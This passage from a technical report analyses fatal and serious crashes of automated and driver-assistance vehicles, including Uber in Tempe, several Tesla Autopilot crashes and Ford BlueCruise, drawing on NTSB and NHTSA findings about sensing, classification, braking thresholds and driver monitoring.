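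The car could have missed Herzberg without stopping completely. Police calculated that if the operator had braked, Herzberg would have had another 0.57 seconds, according to the Phoenix New Times. She would have walked 2.64 feet in that time, and she needed 2.1 feet to get clear.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road with this braking on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, its simulations assumed perfect sensors, and the car in the crash was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the braking worked for pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British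 testing organisation, reached a similar result on a closed course, where a standard Volvo either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or hit it much more slowly.

### Working through the six steps

The sensors worked well enough. The lidar detected Herzberg at roughly 325 feet, close to its nominal range, and the system reported no sensor faults. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than in the dashcam video, where she appears only about two seconds before impact. A police officer driving the same SUV could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away.

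The forward camera that the software used also shows her only in the last two seconds, so the classifier may have relied mostly on lidar and radar. Uber later ran the crash's sensor data through its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the new version identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before it. So the sensor data were good enough for better software to use. But Uber ran this test itself, and because the new version contained many changes, the test doesn't show which of them mattered.

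The software detected Herzberg from 5.6 seconds before the crash onwards, but it never classified her as a pedestrian, and tracking failed each time her label changed. The NTSB writes that the system tracked her until the crash, but this means only that it kept detecting something where she was, without keeping a usable record of her movement.

Prediction failed until 1.2 seconds before impact, partly because of the changing labels and partly because of its rules about goals. At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to pass to the right of an object it treated as stationary. Herzberg was walking to the right, so the plan steered the car towards where she was going.

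The action step also failed. Before the suppression ended, the car slowed from almost 45 mph to about 40 because the software had planned a right turn at the next junction. On a graph of the car's speed, this could be mistaken for a response to Herzberg.

### What was unfamiliar, and what the rules left out

The changing labels are the best evidence that the scene was unfamiliar to the learned part of the system. A person walking beside a bicycle, seen side-on at night, is an unusual combination of familiar things. But a classifier might also change an object's label because the object is distant and returns few lidar points. Neither NTSB report describes the classifier's training data or a test that would distinguish between these explanations.

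The rules are easier to judge, because the NTSB describes them. Engineers designed the software to discard an object's history when its label changed and to treat unknown objects as stationary. The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a marked crossing. It was also designed not to brake hard when doing so could reduce the impact of a collision but not prevent it.

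The NTSB gives two inconsistent accounts of how the software's lack of a provision for jaywalkers mattered. In one passage, it says this is why the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Elsewhere, it says the software could identify pedestrians but could not assume that they meant to cross outside a crosswalk. The second account fits the rest of the design better. If it is right, adding jaywalking as a possible goal for pedestrians would have made no difference by itself, because the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

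A steady "pedestrian" label might have been enough even under the old rules, since the software could predict a crossing from the measured movement of someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian. Keeping her past positions would probably have helped too, but perhaps not enough. When the label "bicycle" held briefly at 2.5 seconds, the software used the little history it had and still predicted that she would follow the lane. The crash seems to have required both a classifier that kept changing her label and rules that worked only if the label stayed the same.

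Uber should have expected people to cross the road there. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training covered jaywalking. A one-day count after the crash recorded 66 pedestrians on about 500 feet of the road, though a nearby musical event probably raised the number. Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, said that over 70% of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections and nearly 75% in the dark. Even if Herzberg's appearance was rare in the training data, her crossing was an ordinary hazard that the engineers could have planned for.

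### The operator and Uber's safety management

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system while distracted by a personal phone. The phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The operator looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the previous lap, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. Just before the crash, the operator looked down for about five seconds, then looked up one second before impact.

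The operator told investigators that the tablet used to supervise the system was the distraction, but its logs showed no interaction at that time. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. Tempe police also concluded that the operator could have prevented the crash. They calculated that an attentive operator could have reacted 143 feet away and stopped 42.6 feet short of her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018).

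The Board considered such distraction a typical result of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes from supervising a system that seldom fails. The operator had completed the same loop 73 times with the system driving. Uber had made the problem worse in autumn 2017 by cutting the crew from two people to one, who had to both watch the road and record unusual events on the tablet. Supervisors rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing the operator, but when they did between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy.

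Uber's self-driving unit had engineers working on system safety, but no operational safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. The Board listed poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and inadequate measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to Uber's safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

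The probable-cause statement does not mention the changing labels or the discarded history, so an investigator has to read the full report and its docket to learn how the software failed. The statement does not determine legal liability either. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) notes that prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and that the company settled with Herzberg's family without admitting liability.

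## Crossing and overturned trucks, 2016 to 2020

Almost two years before the Tempe crash, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a truck that was turning across a Florida highway, and the car's driver died. The company called the circumstances extremely rare. In 2019 another Tesla drove under a trailer in Florida, and in 2020 a third hit an overturned truck in Taiwan.

### Williston, 7 May 2016

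Joshua Brown, 40, was driving his Model S east on US Highway 27A near Williston on a clear, dry afternoon, at 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. An oncoming truck turned left across the eastbound lanes towards a side road. The car hit the right side of the trailer and passed underneath, and the impact tore off its roof. The car travelled about another 910 feet, through two wire fences and into a utility pole.

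Brown had plenty of time to stop. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) puts the sight distance at 1,132 feet, which gave the two drivers up to 10.4 seconds to respond to each other. NHTSA's reconstruction found that the truck should have been visible to Brown for at least seven seconds. With the hard braking that police later measured in Tempe, a car needs about 200 feet to stop from 74 mph, plus about 160 feet if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. Brown could therefore have started reacting about 3.3 seconds before impact and still stopped in time.

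Brown's last recorded action was to raise the cruise speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. After that, the logs show no braking or steering by Brown, no collision warning and no automatic emergency braking, although both safety functions were on. They also show no sign that the software detected the truck, either as a moving vehicle or as a stationary object.

Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. In that time the car detected Brown's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven reminders to hold the wheel and followed six of them with a chime, but Brown always responded before the second, louder chime. The NTSB concluded that Brown was not paying attention to the road but couldn't establish why. It found no evidence that Brown was using a phone or laptop, though the phone and one laptop were too damaged to examine conclusively.

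The car had no event data recorder, and investigators depended on Tesla to retrieve and interpret the logs. The camera images on the car's memory card came from an earlier, unrelated event. Without an image of the trailer from the car's camera, investigators could not check Tesla's first explanation.

### Tesla and Mobileye disagree

Tesla wrote in a blog post on 30 June 2016 that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky", Heavy Duty Trucking reported. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, Tesla also mentioned the trailer's height and its position across the road, and called the combination "extremely rare circumstances".

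The NTSB's findings on the light suggest that contrast could have been poor even without glare. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said that glare was not a problem. But a sun in that position would have lit the side of the trailer facing the car, so the trailer could have appeared as a bright panel against a bright sky.

Mobileye, which supplied the chip that processed the camera images, said in a statement quoted by Electrek that automatic emergency braking was designed to avoid rear-end collisions. It said the current generation was not designed to respond to a vehicle crossing from the side, and that it planned to add detection of vehicles turning across the car's path in 2018. If Mobileye was right, the car would probably also have hit a dark trailer under a grey sky.

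Tesla disputed this, telling The Verge that since January 2016 its cars had braked for anything that interrupted the road surface ahead and matched a consistent radar signature. By this account, the car could have braked for a crossing truck but did not in this case. Tesla blamed the truck's high white side and a radar signature that would have looked much like an overhead sign's.

Tesla's answers to the federal regulator were closer to Mobileye's position. The unredacted parts describe a system designed to detect slow, braking and stopped vehicles facing the same general way as the car, and validated for front-to-rear collisions. The NTSB's description largely reconciles the two accounts. With cruise control on, the car could also brake for an object it couldn't classify as a vehicle, but only if the camera and the radar both detected it. Tesla was therefore right that a general fallback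 existed, but it depended on two sensing systems that were both poorly suited to detecting a trailer from the side.

### Why the side of a trailer is hard to detect

Unlike the Tempe reports, NHTSA's *Investigation PE 16-007* (2017) describes the training data. Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip classified vehicles using a large set of images of their rears. The side of a trailer was not a "true" target in that set, and NHTSA warned that unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent classification.

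The rear of a car or truck is compact, with a lamp on each side, a number plate, and a bumper or wheels close to the road. The side of a trailer is a long, mostly blank panel, and its wheels may be outside the car's lane. At Williston the car's bonnet, about three feet high, slid under the trailer with little more than a scrape. A camera approaching in that lane would have captured the road continuing under the trailer, which could have weakened a check for interruptions of the ground plane. The gap also makes distance harder to judge, because single-camera systems commonly estimate distance from the point where an object meets the road.

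Crossing vehicles also leave less time to react, because a crossing truck enters the lane only shortly before a collision, while a slower car ahead may be in view for many seconds. Before 2011, a research project sponsored by NHTSA ran tests with a target that drove straight across the test car's path. The systems usually recognised the target very late or not at all, whatever their settings. According to the project's final report, braking for such targets could also increase false braking.

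Radar has different problems. It measures how fast the distance to an object is shrinking. If a car travels at speed $v$ and a truck crosses at right angles at speed $u$, the closing speed $c$ for a part of the truck at an angle $\theta$ from straight ahead, still approaching the car's path, is

$$c = v\cos\theta + u\sin\theta.$$

When the truck is straight ahead, $\theta$ is zero and the truck's own speed drops out of the equation. The trailer closes at the car's speed, as a bridge or a road sign would. At two degrees to the side, a truck crossing at 11 mph adds only 0.4 mph to the closing speed. Software of that period often discarded radar returns from stationary objects, and a crossing trailer looks almost stationary to radar.

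A trailer is lower than an overhead sign, but car radars of that generation measured height poorly. From 300 feet away, the middle of a trailer is about one degree above a bumper-mounted radar, and the bottom edge of a typical overhead sign is about three degrees above it. A change in the road's slope can remove much of that difference. The descent towards the Williston junction was 2.15%, or about 1.2 degrees. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in 2016 that, to avoid false braking, the radar ignored what looked like an overhead sign. This filtering made the radar an unreliable check on the camera.

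### No defect, but a design that contributed

NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect in Tesla's emergency braking or Autopilot, but said the closure was not a finding that no defect existed. It had surveyed a dozen carmakers and several suppliers, and none said that its emergency braking through the 2016 model year was designed for crossing vehicles. On a test track, a Model S and a Mercedes C300 avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a realistic dummy car crossing or turning across its path. NHTSA therefore judged the Tesla in line with the industry.

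This supports Mobileye's account more than Tesla's, because the Mercedes failed without a white trailer or a bright sky. But the tests used a dummy car, which is lower than a trailer and has no large gap beneath it, so they don't show whether the trailer's colour or height made detection even harder.

The NTSB reached a harsher conclusion eight months later. It named the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with Brown's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed, because it let Brown disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla's guidance warned against. According to the manual, Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, was for highways that vehicles enter and leave only by ramps, but the software let drivers switch it on elsewhere. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict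 such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

NHTSA did not treat the industry-wide inability to handle crossing traffic as a defect, but the NTSB considered this known limitation a reason to keep Autopilot off roads with such traffic.

### Delray Beach, 1 March 2019

Jeremy Banner, 50, was driving a 2018 Model 3 south on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, Florida, at 6:17 a.m. A truck came out of a farm's driveway on the right, slowed at the stop sign without fully stopping, and began to cross at about 11 mph. Banner's car was travelling at 69 mph, 14 mph over the limit. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports that the car hit the trailer just behind its midpoint, killing Banner and tearing off the roof, then coasted another 1,680 feet.

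Much of the Model 3's equipment was different from that of Brown's car. Korosec (2016), in *Mobileye Is Ending Its Relationship With Tesla on Future Self-Driving Car Tech*, reported that the two companies had announced their split in July 2016. Tesla moved to its own vision software, and the Model 3 had eight cameras instead of the single forward camera that Brown's car had relied on. Tesla had also changed Autopilot in September 2016 to rely more on radar, an update that Musk said would probably have prevented Brown's death. But by Tesla's own account, the radar had contributed to the failure at Williston.

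Bloomberg's *Tesla Failed to Fix Autopilot After Fatal Crash, Engineers Say* (2023) reports testimony from several Tesla engineers that the company made no changes to Autopilot between the two crashes to account for crossing traffic. One of them, Chris Payne, said Autopilot "was not designed to detect that", even though Tesla knew such traffic was possible. Drivers could still switch Autopilot on where vehicles might cross.

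Tesla told the NTSB that neither the collision warning nor the emergency braking was designed to activate for crossing traffic, or to prevent crashes at high speed. It also said that its vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck as an object or threat", according to Associated Press' *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash*. The word "consistently" suggests that the system may have detected the truck some of the time. That would differ from the failure in Williston, where the logs contain no trace of the truck, and partly resemble the unstable tracking in Tempe. Tesla's summary isn't detailed enough to identify the failure more precisely.

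Banner had switched on cruise control 12.3 seconds before impact and Autosteer 2.4 seconds later. The car detected no force on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds, which Tesla said was too short to trigger a warning. After Williston, the company had shortened the time allowed without hands on the wheel and begun locking out drivers who ignored repeated alerts. But on a fast road the first alert still took minutes, so neither change could help in a crash that happened within seconds of the driver switching Autopilot on.

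The software had little time to brake. If the truck was about as long as the one at Williston, its front reached the car's path roughly 2.8 seconds before impact, when the car was about 280 feet away. Hard braking from 69 mph takes about 175 feet, so the car had to start braking within about a second of the truck entering its path. DSHR's Blog (2023) cites a Washington Post reconstruction in which braking 160 feet before impact would have prevented the crash. Stopping in that distance requires braking at about 1 g, close to the limit for most cars on a dry road. Banner could have responded earlier than the software, because the truck was visible before it entered the lane. The NTSB's brief, which the AI Incident Database (2020) reproduces, concludes that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action.

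The Board again blamed the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's overreliance on automation. This time it also listed Tesla's failure to restrict where Autopilot could be used and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check such restrictions.

Banner's family sued, and the trial judge allowed them to seek punitive damages, partly because Tesla had known of the risk from crossing traffic and not modified its technology. A Florida appeal court reversed that decision in February 2025. In *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (Kuntz, 2025), the court describes Autopilot as "state-of-the-art" and holds that Tesla was not liable for the absence of technology that did not yet exist and that it had never advertised. The ruling concerned only punitive damages, for which Florida requires negligence comparable to manslaughter. The argument about missing technology also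 doesn't answer the NTSB's main complaint, because Tesla could have kept Autopilot from switching on at such junctions even if the system couldn't detect trucks.

### Taiwan, 1 June 2020

There is much less evidence about the third crash, almost all of it motorway camera video and press reports of what the driver told police. No public technical report seems to exist, and Tesla has not published the car's logs.

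The video shows a box truck lying on its side across the left-hand lanes of National Freeway 1, near Chiayi, in morning daylight. Its pale roof faces the approaching traffic. A person whom the press identified as the truck's driver stands on the road ahead of it, apparently trying to warn other drivers. A white Model 3 passes this person without obviously slowing. What looks like tyre smoke appears shortly before the car hits the roof of the cargo box. Nobody was reported seriously hurt.

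According to press reports, the Tesla's driver told police that the driver assistance was on, that the car was travelling at about 110 km/h (68 mph), and that they braked when they noticed the truck, but too late. The smoke is consistent with hard braking, but the video can't show whether the driver or the car applied the brakes, whether the car gave a warning, or whether the driver had already overridden the system. The claim that Autopilot was on also depends on the driver's word, and the driver had a reason to blame the car after hitting the truck.

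### The three crashes compared

| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 | Taiwan, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Trailer of a turning truck | Trailer of a crossing truck | Overturned box truck, stationary |
| Surface facing the car | Right side, with a gap beneath | Left side, with a gap beneath | Roof, resting on the road |
| Light | Clear afternoon, sun behind the car | Shortly before sunrise | Morning daylight |
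| Car's speed | 74 mph | 69 mph | About 68 mph (press reports) |
| Collision warning | None | None | Unknown |
| Braking | None | None | Probably just before impact, by whom is unknown |
| Official finding | NHTSA identified no defect; NTSB blamed both drivers and cited Autopilot's design | NTSB blamed both drivers and cited Autopilot's design, Tesla and NHTSA | No public technical finding |

In all three crashes, the car approached a large, flat surface that looked nothing like the rear of a vehicle and had almost no speed along the road. These shared features are a better explanation than the combination Tesla described in 2016, which included a brightly lit sky and a high trailer with a gap underneath. The Delray Beach crash happened about 25 minutes before sunrise, and the roof of the truck in Taiwan reached down to the road, so its height did not resemble that of an overhead sign. The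 Taiwan crash adds only weak support while its logs remain private.

The scene may still have been rare per mile. DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) reports that Tesla had counted 130 million miles on Autopilot by the time of its first statement. TheTrucker.com's *NTSB: Autopilot was in use before Tesla hit semitrailer* (2019) gives Tesla's figure as over a billion by 2019. These totals come from Tesla and include many miles on motorways where no truck can cross, so the low rate of two such deaths in about a billion miles understates the danger on roads like the two in Florida.

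A rare crash can also be predictable. Trucks cross divided highways every day, and usually a driver brakes or the truck clears the lane. The NTSB cites research in which intersection crashes made up 36% of all crashes. The government-sponsored tests had shown by 2011 that emergency braking failed in this situation, and carmakers warned of it in their manuals. BMW, for example, said that its adaptive cruise control would not slow for cross traffic. Trailer sides were rare in Mobileye's training data mainly because the company was building a product to prevent rear-end collisions. More miles of driving would not have filled that gap unless someone had changed the product's purpose.

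Banner's family listed eight earlier incidents they considered similar, though Kuntz doesn't describe them or say how many involved a crossing truck. Such lists should be read with care, because lawyers look for crashes that resemble their own case and have no record of the times a car did brake for a truck.

Restricting Autopilot to motorways without junctions would probably have prevented its use in both Florida crashes. It would not have affected the Taiwan crash, where the car was on the kind of road Tesla recommended.

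### Braking for crossing traffic since 2020

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, added a test in 2020 in which the car turns across the path of an oncoming vehicle, and one in 2023 in which another car crosses straight in front of it. These tests give carmakers a reason to train their systems on side views of vehicles. Wider-angle sensors also make crossing vehicles visible earlier.

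The crossing tests run at up to 60 km/h (37 mph), half Brown's speed of 74 mph. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a car at his speed needs four times as much. The target is a soft dummy shaped like a small hatchback, with visible wheels and bodywork close to the road, so a car can score well in the tests and still fail to detect a high trailer.

The American Automobile Association tested four popular 2022 models from Chevrolet, Ford, Honda and Toyota. At 30 mph, they avoided 17 of 20 collisions with a stationary car ahead. When the target car crossed at a junction, or the test car turned left in front of it, every run ended in a collision, with no warning and no automatic braking. The tests covered ordinary emergency braking systems rather than Autopilot, and newer cars may do better. Still, the limitation NHTSA found across the industry in 2016 was present in common cars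 six years later.

The federal braking standard that NHTSA adopted in 2024 covers pedestrians and vehicles ahead in the same lane, but contains no test with a crossing vehicle. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, has added a real semitrailer to its collision-warning tests, but the test car approaches it from behind.

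## Stopped emergency vehicles and other stationary objects

Cars with driver assistance have also hit the backs of fire engines, police cars and ordinary hatchbacks stopped in the lane ahead, although emergency braking is meant to prevent rear-end collisions. Most of these vehicles looked familiar, but they were hard for the software to handle, mainly because they weren't moving.

### How a car misses a stopped vehicle

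A car's radar measures the same closing speed for a stopped fire engine as for the signs and bridges ahead, as it did for the crossing trailers in Florida. The software has to tell these objects apart by position, but radar measures direction only roughly. An error of one degree shifts the measured position of an object 100 metres away by 1.7 metres, about half a lane, so a lorry on the hard shoulder can appear to be in the car's path. On a bend, the software also has to predict where the lane goes.

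Many designers have therefore made the software discount radar returns from objects it has never detected moving. A car with this software may still follow traffic to a standstill, because its radar was already tracking the vehicle ahead when that vehicle slowed.

Ford programmed the cruise control of its Mustang Mach-E not to slow for a stationary vehicle when the car is travelling above a certain speed. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives that speed as 65 mph, while NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) gives it as 62 mph. Ford explained that the software is more likely to pick the wrong object at long range, and that braking for a bridge could endanger the traffic behind. The owner's manual doesn't mention the rule.

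If the software discounts the radar, the camera has to establish that something is in the lane and standing still. One important cue is how fast the object's image grows. For an object of width $W$ at distance $d$, approached at speed $v$, the angle it fills grows at a rate of about

$$\omega \approx \frac{Wv}{d^2}.$$

When a vehicle approaches a stopped car at 70 mph, the image of the car, if it is 1.8 metres wide, grows by only 0.14 degrees per second at a distance of 150 metres. At 50 metres, the image grows by 1.3 degrees per second, nine times as fast, but even hard braking can't quite stop the approaching vehicle in time from that distance.

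Emergency braking requires more certainty than a warning does. Tesla's early system braked only when the radar and camera agreed. Ford's system gives each detection a confidence score from 0 to 5 and brakes only at 5. Designers set these strict requirements to limit false braking. Suppose, for example, that a car passes 10,000 signs, bridges and parked vehicles for every vehicle stopped in its lane. If the software mistakes one in a thousand of those harmless objects for an obstacle, the car will brake falsely ten times for each real emergency.

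### A cut-out at 70 mph

In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a stopped vehicle that it had been hiding. Suppose two cars are travelling towards a stopped fire engine at 70 mph, one behind the other. The driver in front swerves out of the lane 1.5 seconds before reaching the fire engine. The second car's distance from the fire engine at that moment depends on how closely it was following the first.

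Hard braking at 9 m/s², about the rate police measured in Tempe, stops the second car in 178 feet. Cruise control typically brakes at no more than 3.5 m/s² at motorway speeds, and at that rate the car needs 459 feet to stop.

| Following gap | Distance when the fire engine appears | Time left to start hard braking | Time left to start gentle braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 273 feet | 0.9 seconds | None |
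| 2 seconds | 376 feet | 1.9 seconds | None |
| 3 seconds | 478 feet | 2.9 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

With a gap of one or two seconds, cruise control cannot stop the car in time, even if it detects the fire engine at once. Only emergency braking can, and that function has the strictest threshold. An attentive driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would stop in time from a two-second gap but would hit the fire engine at about 40 mph from a one-second gap.

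### Culver City, 22 January 2018

At 8:40 a.m., a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on was following a large SUV or pickup in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. A fire engine attending an earlier collision was parked diagonally across the lane with its emergency lights flashing. The vehicle ahead moved right to go around it, and the Tesla sped up and hit the back of the fire engine at about 31 mph. The fire engine was empty, and the Tesla's driver reported no injuries.

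The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* reports that the Tesla was travelling at 21 mph when the vehicle ahead changed lanes, three to four seconds before impact. The cruise control then had no vehicle to follow and accelerated towards its set speed of 80 mph. The car detected a stationary object and warned the driver 0.49 seconds before impact, but emergency braking never activated.

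The Tesla had enough time to stop in this crash, although the NTSB notes that a cut-out leaves little time to assess a stationary vehicle. The recorded speeds put the car roughly 115 to 145 feet from the fire engine when the lane cleared, and gentle braking from 21 mph takes only about 40 feet. If the car had held its speed, the software would have had more than two seconds to detect the fire engine and still stop gently. But the software was slow to detect it, and the cruise control treated a lane with no detected vehicle as a clear road. Full braking at the moment of the warning would still have cut the impact speed to about 16 mph.

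The fire engine's angle may have contributed to the delay. The car had the same generation of Autopilot hardware as the one at Williston, whose classifier Mobileye had trained on the rears of vehicles. A fire engine parked diagonally also shows part of its side. But investigators had no camera data, so they couldn't test whether the car would have reacted sooner to a fire engine parked straight.

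The driver had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and never saw the fire engine. Autopilot was on for 29 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 78 seconds. It detected no hands in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds but gave no warning, because below 25 mph it allowed ten minutes without hands on the wheel. The NTSB said the probable cause was the driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, a design that permitted both, and use of the system contrary to Tesla's guidance. The cause statement doesn't mention the late detection.

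### Mountain View, 23 March 2018

Two months later, Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X towards a concrete barrier on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. The driver, Walter Huang, was heading south and approaching a left-hand exit. A gore, a paved triangle that widens towards the barrier, separated his lane from the exit lane. The car moved left into the gore and hit the end of the barrier at about 71 mph. Huang died of his injuries.

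Autopilot had been on continuously for almost 19 minutes when the Tesla crashed in Mountain View, according to IIHS's *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation* (2018). Like the car at Culver City, it was speeding up when it crashed, according to The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Report Says Tesla Was Accelerating at Time of Fatal Mountain View* (2018).

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* gives the probable cause as Autopilot steering into the gore "due to system limitations" and Huang's lack of response. The Board thought a game on his phone had likely distracted him, and that Tesla's ineffective driver monitoring had contributed to the crash. The first failure was therefore in lane following, since failing to recognise the barrier would have done no harm if the car had stayed in its lane.

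The scene was also familiar to Huang. A road layout that is rare in a national data set can still be part of one person's daily commute. The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* reports that Autopilot had steered left towards the same area days earlier and Huang had corrected it. He had told relatives that this had happened there several times.

The NTSB found that Huang would probably have survived if the barrier's crash attenuator, a cushion that absorbs an impact, had been working, the Almanac reports. The attenuator had been damaged in an earlier collision. The NTSB blamed the highway patrol for not reporting the damage and the state's transport department for slow repairs.

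### NHTSA's Autopilot investigation, 2021 to 2024

By the summer of 2021, NHTSA knew of eleven crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes, injuring 17 people and killing one. On 13 August, the agency opened a preliminary evaluation, PE21-020, covering an estimated 765,000 cars. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) records that most of the crashes happened after dark, at scenes marked with flashing lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board. The agency planned to examine how well Autopilot detected hazards, where it could operate and how it kept drivers attentive.

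In June 2022 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002. The agency had dropped one of the original crashes and added six, for a total of 16 involving emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that the collision warning sounded just before impact in most of these crashes, and that emergency braking intervened in about half. The cars therefore often detected the obstacle, but too late. In the crashes with video, the scene was visible for an average of eight seconds before impact.

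Eleven of the 16 crashes had detailed data on the driver. None of these drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, though all had their hands on the wheel. Nine of the cars gave no attention alert until the last minute before impact, if at all. NHTSA concluded that drivers could satisfy Tesla's monitoring without watching the road. It added that misuse by drivers doesn't rule out a defect, particularly if the maker could have foreseen the misuse.

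The agency then widened the analysis to 956 crashes in which someone alleged that Autopilot was on. It studied 446 of them in detail, using video, event data recorders and logs. For the other 510, reported between August 2022 and August 2023, it relied mainly on Tesla's narratives and any data the company supplied. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts the crashes as follows.

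| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off the steering, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Car was using the Full Self-Driving beta | 75 | 1 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully on, or crash unrelated | 81 | 7 |
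| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA based its conclusions on the first three types, which total 467 crashes. Of these, the 211 frontal crashes are relevant here, but not all involved stationary objects. One was a fatal collision with a turning truck in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. In another, a Tesla hit a child who had just got off a school bus. The agency does not say how many of the 211 involved stopped vehicles.

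For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42, and under two seconds in eight. At 70 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react can stop in time if the hazard comes into view when it is at least 3.2 seconds away at that speed. An attentive driver would therefore have had ample time in at least 59 of the 109 crashes, so sudden cut-outs can't explain most of them.

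NHTSA also examined what drivers did in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. This figure doesn't measure how often people using Autopilot stop watching the road, because drivers who looked up and braked in time mostly avoided a crash and so were not in the sample.

NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) attributes the defect to the combination of a system that seemed capable and weak checks on the driver, which left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what Autopilot could do. The agency treated limited detection as a known property of driver assistance that the driver must compensate for. The closing documents give no figures for how early the software detected hazards, although detection was one of the original questions. Tesla had recalled the cars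 in December 2023 to strengthen the driver controls, and NHTSA opened a review of that remedy when it closed the case.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other makers' systems and called Tesla an industry outlier. Autopilot resisted manual steering and switched off its own steering when the driver persisted, while the other systems the agency tested let the driver steer and then resumed. The comparison covered how each system keeps drivers involved, and the published findings don't rank how well the systems detect stopped vehicles.

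### Flashing lights and camera detectors

The early focus on emergency scenes suggested another explanation, that the flashing lights themselves interfere with camera-based detection. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University and Fujitsu ran footage of vehicles with their emergency lights on through four widely used object detectors. They also tested commercial driver-assistance products, most of them dashcams. The detectors' confidence scores for the car rose and fell with the flashes, at times dropping below the threshold for reporting a detection. The researchers named the effect PaniCar and developed software to steady the scores.

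The experiments show that the effect can occur in a camera detector, but they provide much less evidence about whether it caused any of the Tesla crashes. A production car usually tracks objects over time. If its tracker updates ten times a second, as Autoware's does, a dip of a fifth of a second lasts two updates, which a tracker can normally bridge. Flicker could do more harm just after a cut-out, when the car hasn't started tracking the stopped vehicle yet. Many of the Teslas also had radar, which flashing lights don't affect, although the rules on stationary objects limited how much it helped.

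Most of the crashes that prompted the investigation happened after dark, when flashing lights stand out most. But darkness also makes the unlit parts of a vehicle harder to detect and gives drivers less to notice. The Culver City crash happened in full daylight. A direct test would be to replay one of the recordings through the car's own software with the flashing edited out and see whether it detected the vehicle earlier. Tesla released updates meant to improve detection of emergency lights in low light, and NHTSA asked about them in October 2021. It is unclear from the updates whether the lights had confused the older software or the software had made no use of them.

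### Ford's BlueCruise crashes

BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver assistance system, had two safeguards that the NTSB had urged other carmakers to adopt. A camera watched the driver's eyes, and hands-free driving worked only on approved motorways. In early 2024, Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at night twice in nine days.

| | San Antonio, 24 February | Philadelphia, 3 March |
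|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle | Honda CR-V in the centre lane | Hyundai Elantra, behind a disabled Toyota Prius, in the left lane |
| Deaths | Honda driver | Elantra and Prius drivers |
| Ford's speed and the limit | 75 mph in a 70 mph zone | 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone |
| Longest clear view | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds |
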